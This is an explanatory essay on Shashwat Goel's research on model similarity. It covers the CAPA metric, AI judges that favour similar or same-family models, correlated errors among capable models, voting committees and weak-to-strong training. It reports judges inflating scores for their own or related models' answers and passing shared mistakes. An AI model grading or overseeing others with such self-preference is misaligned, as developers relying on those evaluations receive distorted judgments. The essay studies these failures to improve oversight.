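# Shashwat Goel on model similarity and AI oversight

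## Goel's question and his measure of model similarity

Shashwat Goel is a machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany, who works on how language models can evaluate and teach one another. His main contribution to that subject is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), a paper he wrote with eight co-authors. They asked what happens when a model grades or teaches another model that makes the same mistakes. To answer that, they devised a numerical measure of how alike two models are, and the rest of the paper builds on it.

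Goel studied at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad from 2019 to 2024 and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, wrote his thesis there on machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. In the second half of 2023 he was a researcher in MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors. His mentor was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 he began a PhD at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, advised by Jonas Geiping, a group leader there, and Douwe Kiela, chief executive of the company Contextual AI. He still appears to be there. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) give the ELLIS Institute as his affiliation in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, and Arun, another collaborator, lists a 2026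 conference paper by the two of them with Geiping. AIhub's profile *Shashwat Goel* describes his interests as the science of data and evaluations, and how AI can improve iteratively. The views on oversight attributed to him come from jointly written papers and may not match his own in every detail.

Goel conceived the project behind the 2025 paper, proposed the similarity metric and led the experiments on training. Joschka Strüber led the study of AI judges. Ilze Amanda Auzina ran the statistics and worked out the metric's properties, Karuna Chandra analysed how similarity changes with capability, and Geiping advised on the design of every experiment. Goel and colleagues presented the paper as a spotlight poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

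### Models that grade and teach other models

Goel and colleagues define "AI oversight" as using models to score other models' outputs and to label training data. They adapted the phrase from "scalable oversight", a branch of safety research that keeps a human in the loop, but AI oversight in their sense doesn't require one. It is attractive mostly because human preferences and expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, and also because people find it harder to catch a model's errors as the model gets better.

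An AI judge, also called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that scores another model's answers. Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto use judges because free-text answers are hard to grade automatically. Earlier researchers had found that judges favour their own outputs, and the leaderboards rest on the assumption that excluding the judge from the ranking solves this problem. Goel and colleagues doubted this. Human recruiters tend to prefer candidates with skills like their own (affinity bias), and a judge might likewise favour any model similar to it.

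On the teaching side, they studied weak-to-strong training. A small supervisor model, already fine-tuned on a task, labels a set of examples, and the developer fine-tunes a larger student model on those labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up and found that the student can end up more accurate than its supervisor. The two models' initial accuracies don't explain this on their own. Goel and colleagues give the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy, and ends at 75%.

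Shared mistakes matter to both practices, for slightly different reasons. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it will probably pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another, their majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if they all err on the same answers.

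Suppose a supervisor model teaches a student model, and each is right on 70% of questions. If both get the same 30% wrong, the supervisor's labels include only correct answers that the student could already give. If their errors never overlap, the supervisor is right on every question the student gets wrong. A leaderboard would show the same accuracy in both cases. Goel and colleagues use the term "complementary knowledge" for what one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

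So accuracy cannot settle the question. Using their metric, Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to similar models, that students gain more from dissimilar supervisors, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what the metric measures.

### From raw agreement to error consistency

Researchers can compare models by their weights and activations or by their outputs. Goel and colleagues chose outputs, so their method works across different architectures and on models available only through a company's interface. The method needs a model's output for every question, but developers often publish only a total score. Goel and colleagues therefore ask the field to release answers question by question.

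The crudest measure of output similarity is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. High accuracy inflates this measure. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on another 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy and independent errors match on only 50%. Raw agreement would therefore rise over the years as models became more accurate, even if their errors remained independent.

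Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two accuracies and c for the share of questions on which the models' status matches. The share one would expect from independent models is

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is

k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

The numerator is the agreement in excess of chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. Two 90% accurate models whose status matches on 91% of questions have k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and so do two 50% accurate models that match on 75%. In both cases, the observed agreement is halfway between chance and complete agreement.

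Goel and colleagues found two gaps in error consistency. One is that it ignores which wrong answer a model chose. Their example is two models that are always wrong in different ways, which they say score a perfect 1, although the formula divides zero by zero when accuracy is zero. An example from Mishra and colleagues avoids that problem. Two raters answer six three-option questions. They both get the first five right, and on the sixth they choose different wrong options. Their error consistency is 1 because they are right or wrong on the same questions. But it is much better for a judge to disagree with a candidate's wrong answer than to share it, even if the judge is also wrong, because the judge then has some reason to object.

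Error consistency also ignores confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each option, but error consistency uses only the most probable one. It therefore counts outputs of [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] as opposite answers, even though they are nearly the same. It counts [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49] as the same answer, although the first model is almost certain and the second is almost evenly split.

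### Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement

Goel's metric, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA, written κp), applies to multiple-choice questions. It keeps the form of the error consistency formula but replaces both quantities in it.

Let N be the number of questions, and let p₁(x, i) and p₂(x, i) be the probabilities that the first and second model give to option i of question x. Observed agreement is

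C = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(x, i) · p₂(x, i).

For a single question, the inner sum is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own distribution. The outer sum averages this over all questions. This step does not use the correct answers. Two models that put their weight on wrong options raise C only if they put it on the same ones.

Chance agreement does need the correct answers. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let nₓ be the number of options in question x. Then

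E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) · (1/N) Σₓ 1/(nₓ − 1).

The first term is the chance that two independent models coincide on the correct option. The second is the chance that they coincide on a wrong one, on the assumption that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Two models with an average of 0.5 on the correct option have E = 0.5 when there are two options, but only 0.33 when there are four, because three wrong answers give them more room to miss each other. The last step is the familiar one:

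κp = (C − E) / (1 − E).

A score of zero means that the models agree as much as independent models with the same averages would. The score is positive if they agree more than that and negative if they agree less, and it lies between −1 and 1.

Error consistency and CAPA both descend from Cohen's κ, a 1960 statistic with the same form. Cohen designed κ for two people who sort items into fixed categories, and it estimates chance agreement from how often each person uses each category. This doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because "option A" is not a fixed category, and the examiner could shuffle the options without changing the question. Goel and colleagues also considered Scott's π, a close relative that pools the two raters before estimating chance, but rejected it because pooling hides differences in accuracy. For example, on two-option questions, a pair of models with accuracies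 of 20% and 80% has a chance agreement of 0.32, and a pair with 50% each has 0.5. If both pairs agree half the time, the first scores 0.26 and the second scores zero without pooling, whereas Scott's π gives both zero.

Their smallest worked example has two questions with two options each. The correct answer is the first option on the first question and the second option on the second.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average on the correct option |
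|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | [0.9, 0.1] | [0.8, 0.2] | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 |
| Model 2 | [0.7, 0.3] | [0.6, 0.4] | (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 |

On the first question the probability of agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. On the second it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Observed agreement is the average, 0.61. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21.

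Error consistency gives 1 for the same pair, because both models prefer the first option on both questions and so get the same one right and the same one wrong. Goel and colleagues consider this an overestimate, since the second model is much less confident than the first. They also adapted Cohen's κ and Scott's π to use probabilities. These versions give 0.01 and −0.04, which seems far too low for two models that prefer the same options.

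### What the score mixes together

The example also shows a difficulty with CAPA, which gives the second model a lower similarity to itself than to the first model. When the second model is compared with itself, observed agreement is 0.55 and chance agreement is still 0.505, so CAPA is 0.09, compared with 0.21 between the two models.

An extreme case makes the reason plain. Suppose that a model gives 0.6 to the correct one of two options on every question. Compared with itself it has an observed agreement of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and its chance agreement is also 0.52. It scores zero against its own copy. For two-option questions a little algebra turns C − E into twice the covariance, across questions, between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. CAPA therefore picks up whether two models do well and badly on the same questions, and also how widely their confidence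 swings between those questions. A model whose confidence never moves has nothing for the metric to detect, and the result is the same if the constant is 0.99. (The paper's appendix has the score approaching 1 as the probability on the correct option approaches 1. That holds only if the models also share some confident errors.)

The problem is less severe in practice, because real models are more confident in some answers than in others, but it remains. If the second model in the example sharpened its outputs to match those of the first, CAPA for the pair would rise from 0.21 to 0.49, even though neither model's preferred options had changed. Goel and colleagues checked the probabilities they used and found that base models were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right, while models fine-tuned to follow instructions were overconfident. A difference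 in CAPA between these two kinds of model could therefore partly reflect a difference in confidence.

They argue that the measure should include confidence. Two models that both answer [0.8, 0.2] would often differ if each drew its answers at random from those probabilities, so on this view they should score lower than two that are both nearly certain. Mishra and colleagues, including Goel, defend a more extreme result. Two raters give the correct option 0.5 on each of three questions and have identical top answers, but they place most of the remaining probability on opposite wrong options. The pair's CAPA score is −0.128, which means less agreement than chance. Mishra and colleagues call this intuitive because the raters' second choices conflict, which older statistics miss. That is a fair defence for someone who wants to know how a model distributes its uncertainty, but a weaker one for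 a user who sees only the top answer. Either rater also scores just 0.128 when compared with itself.

Anyone who objects to the mixture can use the discrete version, which gives probability 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the rest, so confidence no longer affects the score. A model compared with itself scores 1, provided that it makes at least one mistake, and different wrong answers still count as disagreement. With two options, the discrete version is identical to error consistency, which Goel and colleagues cite as proof that CAPA generalises the older metric. However, the discrete version again treats [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] as opposites. Reporting both versions would be reasonable, since a trend that appears in only one of them is probably a trend in confidence.

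The discrete version leaves another problem unsolved. CAPA calculates chance agreement as if an independent model were equally likely to get each question right, but real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two models are right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 50% on the hard half, with unrelated errors within each half. On two-option questions, their answers match 66% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 70% implies a chance agreement of 58%, so they score 0.19 even though all they have in common is which questions they find hard. Tempting wrong answers have the same effect, since the formula assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the score is used. It is still informative for choosing a judge, because a judge that shares a candidate's error will pass it whatever the cause. It is much weaker evidence that two models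 have the same inner workings or origins.

The correction for accuracy, however, seems to work. In a simulation on their conference poster, Goel and colleagues compared models with uncorrelated predictions, and CAPA stayed at zero, as it should. Mishra and colleagues tested real models, measuring how consistently eight of them answered the same questions in 20 languages and correlating each model's consistency with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.97 when they used Cohen's κ and 0.79 when they used CAPA. Eight models is a small sample, and some of the remaining correlation may well be real, but it fell, as it should if the correction works.

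Goel and colleagues themselves note that the negative half of the scale is compressed. If one model is right on 90% of two-option questions and another always picks the opposite option, they never agree, but their discrete score is only −0.22. CAPA can reach −1 only when chance agreement is exactly 0.5. They consider this harmless for their purposes because training pushes every model towards the correct answers, so some agreement always remains. For preference judgments, where this pressure is absent, they recommend changing the denominator for negative scores to chance agreement minus the lowest agreement that the two averages allow, which gives −1 for the pair in the example.

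The other caveat, which is more serious for a theory of oversight, is that CAPA requires a fixed list of options, while people mostly use language models to write free text. For short answers that a program can match against a reference, Goel and colleagues suggest the discrete version with chance agreement set to a₁a₂, reasoning that two independent models will almost never produce the same wrong string. They offer no metric for longer answers, because existing ways of comparing texts are affected by syntax and style as well as content. Their judge study concerns such longer answers, so they put each question to the models twice, once with options to measure similarity and once without to produce answers for the judge to mark.

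## Comparisons of existing models: biased judges and shared mistakes

Because the models answered each question in both forms, Goel and colleagues could compare the score a judge gave a model with how similar the judge and the model were. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice problems in 14 domains. Goel and colleagues kept the 8,707 of its 12,032 questions that a Qwen model rated as answerable without the options. Nine open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download) then marked free-text answers from up to 39 models. Each judge saw the question and the model's answer, but no reference answer, and returned 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The share of 1s is the model's judgment score.

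### Scores rise with similarity

Judgment scores and CAPA correlated at 0.84 on average across the nine judges. A perfectly fair judge could produce most of this correlation, so it isn't overwhelming evidence of bias. Accurate models deserve higher scores, and they also resemble the judges more because the judges are fairly accurate themselves. If accuracy correlated at 0.92 with both the score and the similarity, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85 between them.

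The partial correlation is the relevant figure for bias. It is the correlation between the judge's scores and its similarity to each model after removing the effect of accuracy. It is calculated by predicting the scores from accuracy alone, predicting the similarities from accuracy alone, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors. The result shows whether models more similar to the judge tend to get higher scores than equally accurate but less similar ones. The last column of the table comes from a regression of score on both similarity and accuracy, and gives the rise in score associated with a 0.1 increase in CAPA at the same accuracy.

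| Judge | Partial correlation | 95% interval | Points per 0.1 CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.81 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.80 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.80 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.77 | 6 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.77 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.66 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.66 | 5 |
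| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.60 | 5 |

All nine correlations are positive. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for between 12% and 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain. The larger judges seem less affected, but the intervals are wide and overlap because there are only 38 or 39 models per judge.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge, gave 71% to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% to Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). But the judge's scores and the multiple-choice results are not fully comparable, because the models wrote out their reasoning before giving free-text answers and did not do so for the multiple-choice ones. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers using the answer key, and found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5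 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in this format. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have deserved a score well above 41% for its free-text answers.

The partial correlations have the same weakness, because they control for multiple-choice accuracy. Controlling for the five informed judges' marks would have been a stricter test and might have lowered some of the correlations. The informed marks do show that the nine judges, working from their own knowledge, accepted too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B did this for both weak and strong models. Qwen2.5-72B caught the errors of weak models but accepted too many from strong models, which are also the most similar to it.

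### Shared errors or shared taste

The term "affinity bias" suggests that a judge likes answers resembling its own. A simpler mechanism would give the same result. Imagine a judge that answers each question itself and passes a candidate only if the two answers match. Its score for the candidate is then just their observed agreement, C, and rearranging the formula for CAPA gives

score = E + κ(1 − E),

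where κ is the discrete version of CAPA and E is chance agreement. For given accuracies E is fixed, so the score must rise in a straight line with similarity. If the judge is right on 50% of ten-option questions and the candidate on 40%, E is 0.23, and an extra 0.1 of similarity adds 7.7 points. The table uses the probabilistic version, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are of about the same size. No preference for a style or for relatives is needed to explain them.

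Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this kind of judge. Using multiple-choice answers from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, they took each company's most accurate model and graded other models against its answers instead of the real key. A model gains whenever it chooses the same wrong option as the judge, and loses whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Models weaker than the judge therefore scored too high and stronger models too low, and some judges inflated models from their own company the most. Style cannot have contributed, because the simulated judge only compared chosen options.

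If judges err because they lack the right answer, giving it to them should help. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025), on which Goel was joint first author, tested this by giving the grader a reference answer and asking only whether a model's free-text response meant the same thing. Agreement with the true marks was measured using Scott's π on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, well above DeepSeek-V3 without it.

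Chandak and colleagues then had people grade 800 responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the latter a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. When strong judges had no reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Shared mistakes would produce that pattern, but so would general leniency. Chandak and colleagues also saw no sign of self-preference among three model graders that had the reference answers. This fits the shared-error explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reference answer also reduces the influence of a grader's taste.

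Answer matching requires a question with a single correct answer, which excludes summaries, translations and most essays. Someone must also already know that answer, so the method is good for fixing benchmarks but much less useful for overseeing a model on problems that people cannot solve. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the model being graded could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers.

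Judges do show something closer to taste when there is no answer key. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, many of them open-ended, in 9,312 judgments. No judge marked its own answers. The study measured family bias by holding the answers fixed and comparing the judges' support for them. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mostly measure whose answers are good. That comparison made the Qwen judge look strongly biased (16 points) and the Yi judge not at all. With the answers held fixed, Yi's answers won about 50% support from the Yi judge and 42% from the other three, while Qwen's won 62% from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. The average lift over all four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

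The effect remained intact after adjusting for human preferences on the same items, although the human labels were noisy, with the two annotators agreeing on only two thirds of the items. Familiarity is a better clue to the cause. A judge assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and adding this measure to the regression shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues call this figure descriptive, not an estimate of how much of the effect familiarity causes. Still, it suggests that judges favor text they might have written, even when no factual error is involved.

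These were mostly models from 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models which of them wrote each answer reduced it slightly.

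Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They do not separate a model's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's, but one can roughly estimate from the two averages that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than outside judges did, and their siblings' about 1.2 places higher. If these estimates are right, excluding a model from judging itself removes only part of the problem, much as Goel and colleagues suspected.

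This design controls for answer quality, because every judge ranks the same text, but not for shared errors. A model that has learned a wrong dose may write it in an answer and then accept it as a judge. The physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete, so nobody can say how often this happened. Neither 2026 study measured CAPA. They support a bias towards related models, but the broader claim that judges favour any model with similar mistakes still rests mainly on the 2025 experiment and the simple mechanism behind it.

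### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were also more similar to each other, which makes the problems above more important. They took 130 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and sorted them into five bands by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its band that came from other developers. The average rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and within the separate categories of each benchmark.

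CAPA depends partly on confidence, so its rise could partly reflect growing confidence. Discrete CAPA and error consistency, which don't use confidence, also rise, so growing confidence can't fully explain the trend. Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, stays flat. This is limited evidence against the trend because the distance doesn't correct for accuracy and puts two confident models that disagree much further apart than two hesitant ones. Rising confidence could therefore hide a growing overlap in errors.

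Goel and colleagues also looked at possible causes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they conclude that difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it (or, in the probabilistic version, that the overconfidence of those models does). From a small comparison with Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention as ordinary transformers do, they concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The comparison shows that a different architecture does not guarantee different mistakes, but it included too few models to measure how much architecture contributes.

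Guessing and the test format are two other explanations that deserve more weight. A model that picks almost at random among ten options cannot share many mistakes with other models, so some rise in similarity is inevitable as models improve beyond guessing, and that rise need not continue. The test format may also contribute. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the MMLU-Pro answer options alone, without the questions, and it still chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The options evidently contain patterns that give answers away. If better models pick up the same patterns, part of their similarity is due to the benchmark, although Chandak and colleagues did not show that models rely on these patterns when they can see the question.

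Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. The rate was 42% among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random errors, and 60% among 71 models on HELM, compared with 33%. They then estimated how the rate varied with accuracy, company and, on the Hugging Face data, architecture and size. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more often, but the effect of accuracy remained after allowing for this.

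This is good support, but it isn't fully independent because one of the two leaderboards is the one Goel and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, so it is not confined to multiple choice. Comparing models from different developers also has a weakness, because some of their similarity may come from undisclosed shared origins. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, with no publicly stated connection between them.

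The trend toward shared errors among good models may be less dangerous than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are nearly right, which may lead accurate models to converge on them. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because two good models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

The evidence is thinner for newer models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 models, including GPT-5.6, each question from ten benchmarks five times. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. Models still shared wrong answers more often than expected. The correction is strict because the baseline includes errors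 that attract every model, which are the errors no AI judge would catch.

They mainly wanted to predict which pairs of models fail together. To measure textual similarity, they compressed the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, because two texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together, and adjusted for character frequency. Excess shared failures averaged 0.086 among the fifth of pairs with the least similar text and 0.167 among the fifth with the most similar text. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing by themselves. The link between textual difference and shared failures was modest (a partial rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and accuracy), but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

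Tieman and Markou use accuracy only as a control, so their analysis shows that newer models still share mistakes, but not that better models share more of them. The finding that shared mistakes increase with capability is well supported for models available up to early 2025. Whether the increase has continued since then is an open question.

### Committees and second opinions

An obvious response to a biased judge is to use several. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far shared errors limit this. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. In their model of voting, each judge's error has a private part, which averages out as the committee grows, and a common part, which does not. If each judge is right with probability p and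 the correlation between the judges' underlying scores is ρ, the error of an unlimited committee voting by majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.6. With judges that are right 80% of the time, the formula then gives an error of 14%. Three fully independent judges of the same quality would err on 10.4% of cases, so they would do better than any number of these. The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good and equally correlated, which real ones are not, but the lesson about independence probably survives that.

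Asking the same model three times brought almost no gain. Choosing models from different companies is not a dependable remedy either, since Li and Hai found no clear extra correlation between models from the same family on the incorrect items after adjusting for capability. They recommend measuring the overlap between particular judges. Using those measurements to set the number of votes needed for approval reduced losses on held-out questions, but most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from accounting for which kind of mistake was worse.

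A second model can also check the first one's reasoning instead of casting a separate vote. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in questions for Qwen2.5-72B, such as a remark that experts favour a certain option, and had another model review Qwen's reasoning and give the final answer. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four kinds of cue. On the fourth, where the user states a preferred answer, GPT-4o lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64%, while GLM-5 raised it to 89%.

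The results fit poorly with a simple rule of choosing the least similar checker. Kimi-K2.5 was the most unusual model in the group by a measure of behavioural distance, and it resisted most of the cues well when it answered alone. On questions with a false claim about majority opinion, it scored 87.5% alone but only 40% when checking Qwen's reasoning. GPT-4o scored 88.7% as a checker on those questions, even though it was about as close to Qwen as models from a single family are to each other. These distances are rough because they rest on just five test prompts. Still, Kimi-K2.5 evidently could find the right answer but failed to overrule a wrong one, and no measure of similarity between answers given separately would have revealed that.

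## Training experiments: what a strong model learns from a weaker one

A supervisor model, unlike one that only accepts or overrules answers, changes its student, and the student sometimes ends up better than the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels, mistakes included, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. With an extra training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%. It recovered much less when predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

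Burns and colleagues explain the gain as elicitation. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor's labels only need to bring out this knowledge, not teach it. They warn that elicitation may be unusually easy in their experiments, because the student's pretraining data already contained human-level answers to such tasks. A future model's superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out.

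Goel and colleagues proposed that the labels can also pass on complementary knowledge, which the supervisor has and the student lacks. If so, researchers should be able to predict a student's gain before training from how little its mistakes overlap with the supervisor's.

### Similarity and gain

The experiments used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The 12 pairs were each run on 15 language tasks, including reading comprehension, sentiment and common sense, for a total of 180 training runs. Every question had one correct option and one wrong one.

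For each task, Goel and colleagues split 10,000 training questions at random into two halves. The supervisor learned from the true labels of the first half and then labelled the second half for the student. Before training the student, they measured how similar it was to the supervisor (CAPA) on separate questions. They defined the gain as the student's test accuracy after training minus its accuracy at the start.

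Similarity and gain correlated at −0.85. Within the 12 pairs, the correlation across tasks ranged from −0.69 to −0.94. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened the overall correlation to −0.35. Similarity alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain, but for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

Most of the raw correlation therefore probably reflects how far behind the student was. A student that can barely do a task can improve a lot with a better supervisor. Its answers are also close to guesses, so its similarity to the supervisor is low. So low similarity can indicate a student that is weak at the task as well as a knowledgeable supervisor.

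The remaining partial correlation of −0.35 is also less certain than it would be with 180 independent runs. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs on the same task. The runs are therefore far from independent. A partial correlation of this size is clearly significant with 180 independent observations, but it would not be with 15. The experiment also provides little evidence about which supervisor a developer should choose for a given task, since the supervisors hardly differed in similarity.

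They also dropped three weaker supervisors from the analysis because some students got worse after training on their labels. These supervisors were less accurate than the students. The results therefore apply to supervisors that are more accurate than their students before training. A less accurate supervisor can make a student worse, even if it correctly labels some examples that the student gets wrong.

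### Elicited or borrowed knowledge

Low similarity before training could reflect knowledge the student lacks or knowledge it has but doesn't yet use. To separate the two, Goel and colleagues also trained each student on the true labels of the first half. They treated this true-label student as representing everything elicitation could bring out. They then grouped the test questions by whether the true-label student and the supervisor each answered correctly, and scored the weak-to-strong student on each group.

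| | True-label student right | True-label student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | 97% | 42.2% |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 71.9% | 12% |

The 71.9% is good evidence of elicitation, because the supervisor got those questions wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to complementary knowledge, because only the supervisor got those questions right. They regard most of the 12% as noise. Retraining a model on a different random subset of the data changes about 11% of its predictions, and when a question has only two options, changing a wrong answer makes it right.

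The 42.2% may not reflect a large transfer of knowledge, even though it is far above 11%. The 11% is an average over all questions, and flips are probably much more common among a model's mistakes, where it tends to be less certain. Suppose that retraining flips 11% of the student's answers and leaves its accuracy unchanged. Half of those flips must then correct mistakes, which amounts to 5.5% of all questions. The true-label student is wrong on only 13.7% of questions, so retraining alone would correct about 40% of its mistakes.

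This doesn't explain why the weak-to-strong student did so much better where the supervisor was right (42.2%) than where it was wrong (12%). Some of that difference may come from the supervisor's labels, and some from difficulty, since questions a small model gets right are probably easier. A good control would be a second student trained on the true labels of the other half and scored on the same groups of questions. Some transfer of knowledge seems likely, but without this control its size is very uncertain.

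The student's results on its training questions suggest why the transfer might be limited. On those questions, it scored 59% where only the supervisor was right and 56% where only the true-label student was right. On new questions, it scored 42.2% and 71.9% respectively. The student evidently fitted many of the supervisor's labels without acquiring the knowledge behind them, and relied on its own knowledge when the questions changed.

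### How high the ceiling is

Burns and colleagues treat the student's accuracy after training on true labels as its ceiling. Goel and colleagues argue that the ceiling should also include questions that only the supervisor gets right. Their averages over all 180 runs follow.

| | Accuracy | Change from start |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% | +7.4 |
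| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Union of supervisor's and true-label student's correct answers | 89.2% | +14.1 |

Weak-to-strong training took the student 3.3 points above its supervisor. The old ceiling is 7.1 points above the supervisor, so training recovered about 46% of the gap (3.3 / 7.1). The new ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, which lowers the share to 33%.

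The same figures show how much each kind of knowledge could contribute. The true-label student alone was right on 10% of questions (89.2 − 79.2), and the supervisor alone on 2.9% (89.2 − 86.3). Goel and colleagues say that complementary knowledge plays a "crucial role" in the gains. That seems too strong if they mean knowledge that elicitation could not have supplied, because even perfect transfer of the supervisor's knowledge would have added less than 3 points.

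The union is also a very loose upper bound, because it counts a question as solved if either model is right. That assumes someone knows which model to trust whenever they disagree. Nobody could learn anything from coin flips, yet replacing the supervisor with them would raise the union to 93%, because they would be right on half of the true-label student's mistakes.

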